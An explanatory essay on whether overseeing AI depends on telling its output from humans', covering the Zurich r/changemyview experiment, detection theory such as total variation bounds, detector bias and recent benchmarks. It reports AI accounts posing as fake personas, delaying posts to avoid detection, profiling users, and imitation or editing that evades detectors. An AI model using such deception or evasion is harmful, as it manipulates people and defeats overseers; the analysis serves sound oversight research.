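# Whether Overseeing AI Requires Telling It Apart from Humans

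## What telling an AI from a human means, and what oversight uses it for

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it does and being able to correct it, stop it or hold someone responsible for it. Many methods of oversight assume that an observer can tell the AI's writing, accounts or behaviour from a person's. For example, a school that bans AI essays has to recognise them, and a website that limits bots has to find them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write much like people, so it matters whether oversight requires telling the two apart.

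The rules of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, forbid undisclosed AI content. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models write replies to 1,061 posts there and published them through accounts that passed as ordinary users. One reply was in the voice of a male survivor of statutory rape, and another in that of a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft of the results, reported that the most successful version of the system got the original poster to acknowledge a change of mind 18% of the time, against about 3% for ordinary comments. It also reported that users "never raised concerns" about AI authorship. According to the moderators' statement, the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), they found out because the researchers told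 them. By then, Reddit's administrators had removed some of the accounts for breaking the site's terms of service, but thirteen were still active.

Writers on AI governance disagree about how much the word "oversight" covers. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for limits that people set before a system runs or enforce while it is running, and "oversight" for policy-level work and for what happens afterwards, such as finding a failure, repairing it or making someone liable for it. A broader sense of "oversight" that includes stopping the system is more useful for a case like the Zurich one. Manheim and Homewood hold that oversight cannot prevent anything without control. A moderator who could spot a bot but not remove it would provide little oversight. Under either definition, somebody has to detect the problem first.

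### Content, actors and conduct

Suppose a moderator had become suspicious of one of the Zurich accounts during the study. She might have wanted to know whether a machine wrote the comments, whether a machine was operating the account, or whether the account was behaving as a person would. The first question is about content, the second about the actor, and the third about conduct, and their answers can differ.

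The content came from AI. For each post, the researchers' software generated sixteen candidate replies, a language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the winner was posted on the forum. It is harder to say whether the actor was an AI or a human, because the accounts were only "semi-automated" and a researcher reviewed every comment. As for conduct, the software waited a random interval before posting, centred on fifteen minutes and never under ten, so looking for instant replies would not have exposed the accounts. In one arm of the experiment, another model read the poster's last hundred posts and comments to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a patient human could have done too. The false identities were also a matter of conduct. A moderator told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics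 concerns* (2025), that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation, which humans can also break.

Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum under her own name is a human actor with AI content, while a program that reposts flood warnings written by a weather office is the reverse. A single text can also mix human and AI work. In *Who Wrote This?*, the mathematical scientist Santiago Schnell (2026) lists writers who let a model correct only their grammar, who take its outline but write every sentence, or who supply an argument and then rebuild the model's draft paragraph by paragraph. He doubts that there is a single boundary past which such texts become "AI-written". He also describes how an accusation can go beyond its evidence. A teacher might notice that a passage resembles machine text and infer that a machine produced it, then that the student used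 AI, and then that the student broke the rules. Each inference needs its own evidence, and the same would be true for the moderator with her suspicious account.

### Turing's game and the finished text

The best-known test for telling a machine from a human comes from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In most later versions, the interrogator has to say which of two partners is human. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would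 have no more than a 70% chance of answering correctly after five minutes.

Schnell points out that a detector of AI text lacks the interrogator's main advantage, although their tasks look the same. The interrogator can choose each question based on the last answer, return to an inconsistency, or drop an unproductive line of questioning. A detector gets a finished essay or comment and can't ask for more. An interrogator who adapts as well as possible will do at least as well as one with a fixed list of questions, because she could always choose to use that list herself.

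A moderator who reads an account's old comments is doing detection. Messaging the account and following up on the reply is closer to Turing's game, but Turing's interrogator knows that exactly one of the players is a machine, whereas the moderator has a single account to judge and little idea how common AI accounts are. Whoever runs the account can also answer her message personally, so a convincing reply might show that a person was there at the time without showing who wrote the earlier comments.

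### Distinguishable by whom, and from what

Distinguishability is how well a given observer, with given evidence and resources, can tell whether something came from an AI or a human. Any claim about it has to specify the observer and the evidence, as Turing did in his forecast about an average interrogator and five minutes of typed conversation. The same AI may become easier or harder to recognise when the observer, the evidence, the computing power or the number of samples changes.

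*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy in telling an AI from a human depends on both the observer and the kind of AI. It uses 557 pairs of transcripts from a Turing test in which human judges questioned one human and one AI. The judges identified the human in 54.6% of the pairs, not far above chance. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right in 89.4% when it processed the transcripts without the judges' messages. But it was right in only 59.0% of the pairs where the AI was ELIZA, a crude pattern-matching chatbot from the 1960s. The language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

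An observer may fail to tell an AI from a human because the text contains no difference or because the observer misses it. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two causes. The study collected answers from people and from GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, then showed judges one answer of each kind and asked which was the AI's. On a standard scale of sensitivity, where zero means guessing, human judges scored 0.77 and GPT-5 as judge scored 2.09. A simple statistical model that used features such as typing errors and the density of punctuation identified the source with 92.5% accuracy. The text therefore did contain a difference, and the human judges' trouble came mostly from missing it. People's failure to tell the two apart is thus weak evidence that no other method could.

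Telling an AI from a human depends on the available evidence as well as the judge's skill. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used an older experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ELIZA to compare people who had questioned the witnesses live with others who only read the transcripts. The questioners were right 64.8% of the time and the readers 48.6%. Some of that gap may come from recruitment, since the questioners arrived through social media and the readers were psychology students. The readers did worse on longer transcripts. In principle, extra text cannot hurt the best possible detector, which could always ignore it, but the students were not ideal detectors. The short transcripts may also have been easier, because the live questioners could stop as soon as they felt sure.

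Turing's paper gives an example of how computing power can help an observer tell two things apart. He remarked that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine is making random choices, because a machine that takes its choices from the digits of π looks much the same. She could tell if she were able to calculate π and thought to compare its digits with the machine's choices. Actual judges benefit less reliably from more computation. Hager and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.7% when they let it do more step-by-step reasoning before answering, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 63.2% with no reasoning to 58.4% with the most.

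The number of samples can matter more than any of this. A guess based on one comment that is right 60% of the time is too unreliable to justify a ban, but a majority vote over 101 comments from the same source is right about 98% of the time if the errors are independent. On a forum, moderators rely on the account to link comments to one source, so an operator who spreads the comments over a hundred accounts leaves them with only a weak guess about each. More comments also help only if the sources being compared differ. Statisticians measure this difference by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with no overlap.

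### Inspection and record

Identification by inspection means working out from the text or behaviour alone that an AI was the source, whether by reading a comment, running a detector on it or questioning the account. Identification by record means knowing the source from a mark, signature, log or credential made when the content was produced or the account was opened. In the Zurich case, the moderators learned nothing from inspection and identified the accounts by record, using the researchers' own list.

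Reddit has since adopted some of each. In March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a form of record, an "[App]" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways (summarised in PPC Land, 2026). According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit also inspects conduct for signs of automated posting and asks the few accounts it finds suspicious to prove that a person is present, for instance with a face scan or a passkey on their own device. That proof concerns only the actor, so a Zurich researcher could have passed the check on a phone and gone on posting text from a model.

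A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer places in a model's output for a matching detector to find. It belongs with records because the developer has to put it there in advance, even though the evidence is in the text itself. A signed history of how a document was made is also a record, but it accompanies the text. Schnell cautions that a valid signature does not show that the history is true or complete.

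### What oversight does with the answer

One use of telling an AI from a human is to apply rules that exist only for AI. Once the r/changemyview moderators had the list of accounts, they declared that every comment from those accounts broke their rule on undisclosed AI, and they locked the comments without having to judge each one. The rule would not have applied if people had written the same words.

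Another use is to find who is responsible. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by taking actions with little supervision, and its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Visibility into AI Agents* that governing agents requires information about who uses them, and where, why and how. When someone does harm with an agent, the authorities need a way to trace the agent to that person. The agent can also be difficult to stop, because it may start other agents to do parts of its work, and Chan and colleagues noted that nobody had a method for determining when this had happened. They propose agent identifiers, records attached to an agent that show whether an AI is involved and which one. On r/changemyview, it was easy to find who was responsible because the researchers had identified themselves. The moderators complained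 to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

Overseers can also use the distinction to trigger alerts. Manheim and Homewood give the example of anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour so that a person can step in when alerted instead of watching constantly. Timing matters with agents because an agent can take several consequential steps before anyone notices the first.

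These uses have different requirements. To apply a rule about AI, an overseer has to establish that something is an AI, and has to be fairly certain if a penalty depends on it. Knowing this does little to help someone find the responsible person, because they need a name. An alarm can be useful even if it is wrong quite often, as long as the check that follows takes little time and money.

### The necessity argument

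If oversight leans on the distinction in all these ways, then losing it looks serious. The necessity argument puts the worry in four steps:

1. Some duties and remedies apply only to AI.
2. People can apply them only if they can identify the AI.
3. Identification needs an observable difference in output or behaviour.
4. Capable models remove that difference.

Therefore oversight fails.

The first two premises are about rules and the people who enforce them, and Chan and colleagues' case for visibility is their most direct support. The third is about evidence. The fourth is a factual claim about AI models, and whether it holds depends on the observer, the evidence, the computing power and the number of samples. "Fails" may mean only that the duties and remedies specific to AI lapse, or it may mean that nobody can check, correct or stop these systems at all, or hold anyone responsible for them.

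The opposite view is that an AI nobody could tell from a person would need no special oversight, because whatever keeps people in check would also keep the AI in check.

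## The limits on any detector

The fourth premise of the necessity argument is that capable models remove the observable difference between AI and human output. Statisticians can calculate how well the best possible detector would perform for a difference of a given size. This limit applies to every method of identification by inspection, including methods not yet invented, because it depends only on how often people and AI systems produce each possible text.

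### Measuring the difference

Suppose that people on a forum thank each other in only three ways, and that the forum's bots use the same three.

| Message | Share of human messages | Share of bot messages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| "Thank you!" | 20% | 40% | 0.2 |
| "thx" | 30% | 10% | 0.2 |

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the gaps, which here is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. Halving avoids counting the same difference twice, since bots that use one message more often must use another less often.

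A moderator who flagged every "Thank you!" as a bot's would catch 40% of the bots' messages and wrongly flag 20% of people's. If she also flagged every "Thanks", she would catch 90% and wrongly flag 70%. In both cases, her detection rate is 20 percentage points above her false positive rate, and no other choice of messages gives a wider margin. For any two sources, a detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV.

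Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) applied this rule to plagiarism in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* A useful checker might have to catch more than 90% of AI essays while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of human ones. That requires a TV of at least 0.89, which is impossible if human and AI writing overlap by more than 11%.

TV also determines the smallest possible average error. Schnell's derivation assumes an ideal detector that knows exactly how often each source produces each text and receives equal numbers of texts from both. It does best by naming the source that produces the text more often, and it is wrong whenever the text came from the other source. Adding up these errors over all possible texts gives half the overlap between the sources, or (1 − TV)/2.

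On the imaginary forum, the overlap is 50 + 20 + 10 = 80%, so even the ideal detector gets 40% of messages wrong. Both of the moderator's rules match that. Flagging only "Thank you!" misjudges 20% of human messages and 60% of bot messages, while also flagging "Thanks" misjudges 70% and 10%. Her choice of rule determines whether most of the errors are flagged humans or missed bots, but the average error rate stays at 40%.

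If TV is 0, the smallest error is 50%, the same as random guessing. The error can reach zero only if TV is 1, which means that no text could have come from both sources. That condition is hard to meet for ordinary prose, because a person could have written almost any paragraph that a model writes.

### The ceiling on AUROC

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random AI item as more AI-like than a random human item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The main theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues puts a ceiling on this number for every detector:

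AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof uses the rule that at a false positive rate of *x*, the detection rate is at most *x* + TV. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots a detector's detection rate against its false positive rate as its threshold varies. The curve lies inside a square with sides of length 1, and by the rule it can't rise above a line that starts at height TV and slopes up to the top of the square. The area above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle from the square leaves 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same formula written differently.

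| TV | Smallest average error | Highest detection rate at a 1% false positive rate | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 11% | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 51% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 91% | 0.995 |

AUROC can make a detector look better than it would be in use. If TV is 0.5, the AUROC could be as high as 0.875, but a school that tolerates false accusations against only 1% of honest students will miss about half of the AI essays. Even at a TV of 0.9, where the AUROC could be as high as 0.995, the detector would still get at least one text in twenty wrong on average.

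Even the best detector falls short of the ceiling for many pairs of sources. For the three thank-you messages, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.68, but the best possible ranking has an AUROC of only 0.65. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that, given a distribution of human text, one can construct an AI distribution whose best detector reaches the ceiling. A tighter formula would therefore need more information than TV.

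TV counts every difference between two sources, including those that no computer could find in practice. Language models choose their words using a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number called the seed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who developed a well-known watermark, objected that this makes the theorem empty, because a model can produce only the texts that its seeds lead to, and a person would almost never type exactly one of those. TV is therefore nearly 1 whatever the texts look like.

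Sadasivan and colleagues replied that a detector could not exploit this difference without knowing the seed, much as Turing's observer could not recognise the digits of π without calculating them. They defined a computational version of TV, which counts only the differences that a program can find in a reasonable time. They proved that, for such programs, the ceiling is only negligibly higher than it would be if the model's choices were truly random.

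### What more samples can do

Moderators can often look at an account's whole history, not just one comment. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) base their reply to Sadasivan and colleagues on such a case, a Twitter account with many posts. They argue that if human and AI writing differ at all, enough independent samples will reveal the difference.

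For example, suppose one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 60%, and someone has to work out which one a friend is tossing. The TV for a single toss is 0.1, so a guess after one toss will be wrong at least 45% of the time. In 265 tosses, the fair coin lands heads about 132 times on average and the biased coin 159 times. Calling the coin biased if there are at least 146 heads gives an error rate of about 5% with either coin. The TV for a single toss is still 0.1, but the TV between two complete records of 265 tosses is about 0.9.

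The proof for text follows the same plan. If TV is δ, the AI produces some set of texts more often than people do, by a margin of exactly δ. The detector counts how many of its *n* samples belong to that set and attributes them to the AI if the count is above the midpoint between the counts expected from the AI and from people. The chance of error is at most e^(−nδ²/2) for each source, so errors shrink exponentially as *n* grows. For the two coins, this formula guarantees 5% error only after 600 tosses. That is more than the direct calculation requires, because the formula has to hold for every pair of sources with the same gap.

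The number of samples needed in this argument grows in proportion to 1/δ². At the same 5% error rate, it takes about 1,080 tosses to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 55% of the time. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, it takes about 27,000, and few accounts have posted that many comments. A watermark would reduce the number of samples needed by increasing the total variation distance between AI and human text.

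Sometimes far fewer samples are enough. Suppose an AI writes like people, except that one comment in ten, at random, contains a phrase no person would use. The TV is again 0.1, but 29 comments are enough to catch this AI 95% of the time without ever accusing a human. Chakraborty and colleagues present their result as the number of samples a detector requires, but their proof shows only that this number is enough. They also treat the AUROC ceiling as a value the best detector always reaches. A single toss of the two coins is a counterexample, since the ceiling is 0.595 and the best achievable AUROC is 0.55. Neither problem affects their main conclusion that the error goes to zero as independent samples accumulate.

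They also tested the idea on real text, using passages by people and by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one.

The two theorems are consistent. Sadasivan and colleagues' ceiling applies to whatever the detector receives. If it receives one comment, the limit depends on the TV between single comments, and if it receives an account's entire history, on the much larger TV between histories. Chakraborty and colleagues use the same formula, with the TV for *n* samples in place of the TV for one. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues' 2023 survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, presents the two results together and describes the one case in which more samples would not help. If a model's distribution matched the human one exactly, TV would be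 0 for any number of samples.

### When samples are not independent

The improvement depends on each sample adding new evidence. If somebody writes down every coin toss five times, a list of 1,325 results contains only 265 tosses. Text has a milder form of this problem because the sentences in an essay share a topic, a style and often a source. Sadasivan and colleagues raise this as an objection to the reply. They add that a teacher can hardly ask a student to write several essays for one assignment.

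Chakraborty and colleagues also have a version of their theorem for dependent samples. They divide a text into groups, such as the sentences on one topic, and use a number ρ between 0 and 1 to measure how strongly each sentence depends on the earlier ones in its group. The stronger the dependence, the more samples the detector needs. But the theorem guarantees detection only when dependence is weak. With a TV of 0.1 and groups of ten sentences, the proof works only if ρ is below about 0.056. Detection may well be possible with stronger dependence.

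More text also helps a detector only if it all comes from the same source. Software drafted all the comments on the r/changemyview accounts, so pooling them would have made sense. If a person and a model take turns writing on an account, the pooled comments are a mixture, and a confident answer about the account may be wrong about any particular comment.

Schnell points out that even with a single source, the error is not guaranteed to approach zero as the text grows. That depends on later paragraphs continuing to differ in ways the earlier ones did not already show.

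### Whose writing counts as human

The discussion so far has used one distribution for human writing and one for AI writing. Ghosal and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that all human writing follows a "monolithic" distribution. The theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues does not strictly require this assumption, because it holds for any two distributions, such as those of one student and one model. But a detector in everyday use has to handle many kinds of writer at once.

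Schnell's examples include a mathematician proving a lemma, a schoolchild in an exam, and a scientist writing carefully in a second language. No single distribution describes all their writing. AI writing also varies with the model, the prompt and any later revision, but there is some evidence that human writing varies more. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports a distance of 0.47 among human texts and 0.30 among texts from language models. The distance between the two groups was 1.60, so variety in human writing does not by itself mean that it overlaps with AI writing.

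The best-known evidence that detectors can harm people who write differently is now mainly of historical interest. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on human-written essays, 91 of them for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

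Liang and colleagues traced much of this to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models favour probable words. People with a smaller English vocabulary also use probable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. The detectors were responding to a real feature of AI text that some human writing shares.

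The study was small, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2, so its percentages are weak evidence about current detectors. Turnitin, which sells software for detecting plagiarism and AI text, later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Schnell cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test for American graduate schools. Their detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, and the study found no disadvantage for non-native writers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) cautions that high scores for non-native academic writing may come from the subject or the conventions of a discipline rather than the writer's command of English.

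A better detector might not solve the problem. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) considers a university that receives one essay from each student and does not know how each of them normally writes. Suppose a tenth of the students write so much like the AI that the total variation distance between their writing and the AI's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must flag at least 75% of these students' honest essays. Even if it never flags an honest essay by anyone else, it will flag at least 7.5% of all honest essays, or about 750 at a university with 10,000 students.

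The university might instead insist that no honest student face more than a 1% risk of a false accusation. The detector could then catch at most 6% of AI essays, even if only one student writes that much like the AI, because the university applies the same rule to everyone. If it knew how each student wrote, it could be stricter with essays by students whose style is very different from the AI's.

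Garland also derives a limit for groups that a university can identify, such as students who share a first language or a degree course. A detector's average false positive rate for such a group is at least its detection rate minus the total variation distance (TV) between the group's pooled writing and the AI's. For example, if the TV is 0.5 and the detector catches 80% of AI essays, it must flag at least 30% of the group's honest work.

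All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how many students write within 0.05 of an AI, and if none do, Garland's first two limits become much weaker. Still, the result shows that detection can be unfair to some people even if AI models never improve. Garland argues that the remedy for overlap is richer evidence, such as drafts, oral defences or profiles of each student's writing from several assignments.

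### Edited text

People also edit AI-generated text, which can bring it closer to human writing. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, worked out when such editing makes detection impossible. They assume that each word depends on a fixed number of the words before it. They also assume that editing gives every word the same chance of coming from a source other than the AI, and that the new words can depend on everything written so far.

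How well a detector can do on edited AI text changes at an exact threshold of editing. If the editing is heavier than this, the edited text can exactly match one of the human styles a detector has to allow for. The false positive rate and the rate of missed AI texts then add up to at least 100% in the worst case, which is no better than guessing, and longer texts do not help. With lighter editing, there are tests whose error rates both approach zero as the text gets longer.

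The three thank-you messages illustrate the boundary. Suppose we replace a random half of the bots' messages with messages from someone who writes "Thanks" and "thx" equally often. The share of "Thank you!" falls from 40% to 20%, "Thanks" stays at 50%, and "thx" rises to 30%. These shares match the human ones exactly, so even a million messages would not expose the bots. If we replaced fewer than half, "Thank you!" would still be too common, and a moderator who saw enough messages could notice.

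When the match is exact in this example, half of the messages no longer come from a bot. The result therefore applies more to mixed writing than to untouched AI output. If the AI's style is already close to that of one admissible writer, less editing is needed to match that writer. A detector that flags the edited text will then also flag that writer just as often.

The boundary is exact only under the assumptions of the model, which greatly simplifies real writing. The ideal test also requires knowing every admissible human style and the amount of editing, which nobody knows in practice. Li and colleagues used one practical idea from the test, capping how strongly any single word can count in favour of a human author. In an experiment that replaced 20% of AI text with human text, this cap raised the average detection rate of each of the seven detectors they tested.

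### What a flag is worth

Even if human and AI writing are far apart, a flag can be weak evidence when AI text is rare. Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and passes 95% of human ones. By the rule about rates, this requires a TV of at least 0.9. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, the detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

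If half of the essays came from AI, the same detector would produce 4,750 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. A teacher who knows only the detector's error rates cannot tell which situation she is in.

A score such as "98% AI-generated" does not overcome this limit. Schnell points out that the score might estimate how many sentences look AI-written, or rank the text against a reference collection. Even if the developer meant it as a probability, it would be accurate only where AI text was as common as in the collection used to calibrate the detector. A reader could be certain that AI wrote a particular essay only if no human could have written it.

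If 1% of essays come from AI and the detection rate stays the same, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%, or one human essay in 2,000, for 95% of flags to be correct. Getting more evidence about each flagged essay may be easier. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 78% of the essays that both checks flagged would be AI-written. Running a similar detector on the same essay would probably add much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

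The 16% figure is a serious problem if a school punishes students based on a flag, but less of one if a teacher uses the flags only to choose which essays to examine more closely. She would have 590 essays to examine instead of 10,000, and they would include 95 of the 100 AI essays.

### Whether the gap is closing

The theorems describe what happens to detectors if TV falls, but they do not show that it is falling or that it will reach zero. Sadasivan and colleagues explicitly assume that more advanced models have a smaller TV from human text, and they support this assumption with two experiments. In one, they trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three symbols, and the larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the other, they compared text from GPT-2 models of four sizes with text from the web.

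Nobody can calculate TV directly for real text, because there are far too many possible passages. For the GPT-2 comparison, the researchers sorted the vocabulary into five groups and looked only at the sequence of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. Grouping words can hide differences between two sources but cannot create any, so the true TV may have been much higher and may not have followed the same trend. All four models also date from 2019.

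*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) argues that detection is only temporarily possible because of what training aims to do. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which reduces KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. By a standard inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), so if KL divergence went to zero, TV would too.

That is correct, but KL divergence adds up over the length of a text. If it were 0.01 per word, the inequality would limit TV to 0.07 for a single word. Over 300 words, KL would total 3 and the limit would be above 1, which rules out nothing because TV can't exceed 1. A model's text can therefore be very close to human writing word by word and still be easy to recognise over a page.

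Predicting human text is also only the first stage of training. Developers then train this "base model" to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and this post-training can make its writing less like human writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had base and post-trained models continue the same human-written openings. The post-trained models' text had less in common with a large collection of human writing, and detectors flagged it more often. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) likewise attributes much of what detectors pick up to post-training. Most people use post-trained models, so the AI writing they encounter does not necessarily become more human as models get better at predicting human text.

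Text can look human to existing detectors even when its total variation distance (TV) from human text is well above zero. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector trained on text from eight versions of a model was least accurate on the base version, but was still right 97% of the time.

Results like this one can be used to estimate TV. As Garland explains, a detector that is right a fraction *a* of the time, on equal numbers of human and AI texts, shows that TV is at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 97% therefore implies a TV of at least 0.94 for the kind of text in the test, apart from sampling error. A detector that does no better than chance gives no comparable upper limit, because a better detector might succeed on the same texts, so even a series of failed detectors could not establish the fourth premise on its own. One reliable detector is enough to refute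 that premise for the texts on which it works.

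## How distinguishable AI writing and conversation are now

### Finished texts

Detectors now work well enough on ordinary AI prose to refute the fourth premise for that kind of text. The best evidence is *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026), which tested whether general-purpose language models can recognise AI writing. The test used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets of student essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. The models received one document at a time, with instructions but no examples (a "zero-shot" prompt), and had no web access or other tools.

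Each model was prompted to estimate separately how much of a document's wording came from an AI and how much of its ideas, meaning the claims, events and organisation. Ten models judged the whole collection, and 72 judged a sample of 860 documents. The table compares three of the ten with Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained for this task.

| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Fully AI texts caught | AI wording of human ideas caught |
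|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 0.00% | 96.7% | not scored |

The false positive rates come from 9,687 English documents that the researchers were confident were human-written. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one as AI-written, and Pangram flagged none.

Carbon's detection rate is about 97 percentage points above its false positive rate, so the total variation distance (TV) between the human and the fully AI texts is at least about 0.97 on this test set. Including the human texts in other languages raises Carbon's false positive rate to 0.3%, but the bound is still about 0.97. The two sets of texts therefore overlap by at most about 3%, apart from sampling error.

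This bound covers every difference between the two collections, including accidental ones. The human texts might be older, for example, or the models might have seen them in training. Desai and colleagues checked for both. When they changed every year to "2026" in 190 dated documents, the three models in the table changed at most four verdicts on either question, no more than when given the same prompt twice. On 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the rest of the fiction. Accidental differences like these probably explain little of the result.

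One author works for Pangram Labs, which also gave the project credits, and another works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Pangram gains little from the main finding, since general-purpose models matched its product and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with Pangram's $376. Its connection to the paper matters more in a further test on recent news, where articles counted as human based on Pangram's verdicts.

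The models did worse when an AI had written up or polished a person's ideas, partly because the study counted a text as AI prose if it had passed through a model at all. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Labeling such a text human is arguably not a mistake. A school or forum would have to decide how much AI editing its rule allows before it could measure how often a detector is wrong.

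The reverse case, in which a person puts an AI's ideas into their own words, is harder to judge because the collection has only 50 examples. Carbon recognised the AI's ideas in 62% of them. Claude Fable 5.2, which was run only on the smaller sample, recognised them in 98%. The models' explanations often cited an explicit moral as a sign of AI ideas and precise technical detail as a sign of human ones.

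This ability is recent. On the smaller sample, GPT-4o (2024) was right about both wording and ideas only 27% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 91% for Fable 5.2 (November 2026). In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Many people mocked *Granta*, which had published the story, for asking Claude whether this was true. The author was later cleared.

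More capable models are much better at recognising AI text. Across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, the correlation between that score and detection accuracy was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. All the models judged the same documents, so the correlation does not show whether text from more capable models is harder to recognise.

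Earlier work found prompted models much weaker at detection. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared several kinds of detector, using models that were already old. Its best prompted model, GPT-4o-mini, reached an AUROC of 0.909, while its trained classifiers reached at least 0.994 on the kinds of text they were trained on. All of those classifiers did worse on text from a different source. Desai and colleagues' results supersede the finding about prompting, but unfamiliar text is still a problem for any detector trained on a fixed set of examples.

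### Disguised and short texts

Most of the AI texts in Desai and colleagues' collection were not disguised. A July 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI shows how much difference disguise can make. It used 495 passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before ChatGPT. Three language models read five passages by each author and wrote a new one in the same style. The models also wrote a passage on the same topic from a plain prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog.

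| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% |

Pangram's figures imply a TV of at least about 0.90 between the human passages and the imitations, so even the disguised texts were far from matching human writing. Imitations of scientists were the hardest to catch, and each detector missed at least about a quarter of them. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. Originality.ai missed only nine of the same 33, so at least seven of the texts that Pangram missed were still detectable.

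Five sample passages and a short instruction raised the miss rate from almost zero to 10% or more. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing software, manual editing or combinations of disguises, all of which an operator could use. These detectors would catch nearly every student who pastes in a chatbot's plain answer, but they are less reliable against someone who makes a small effort to evade them.

Length also affects detection. Jabarian and Imas found that the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai all became less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Many forum comments are only a sentence or two, while Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words and Epoch AI's about 500.

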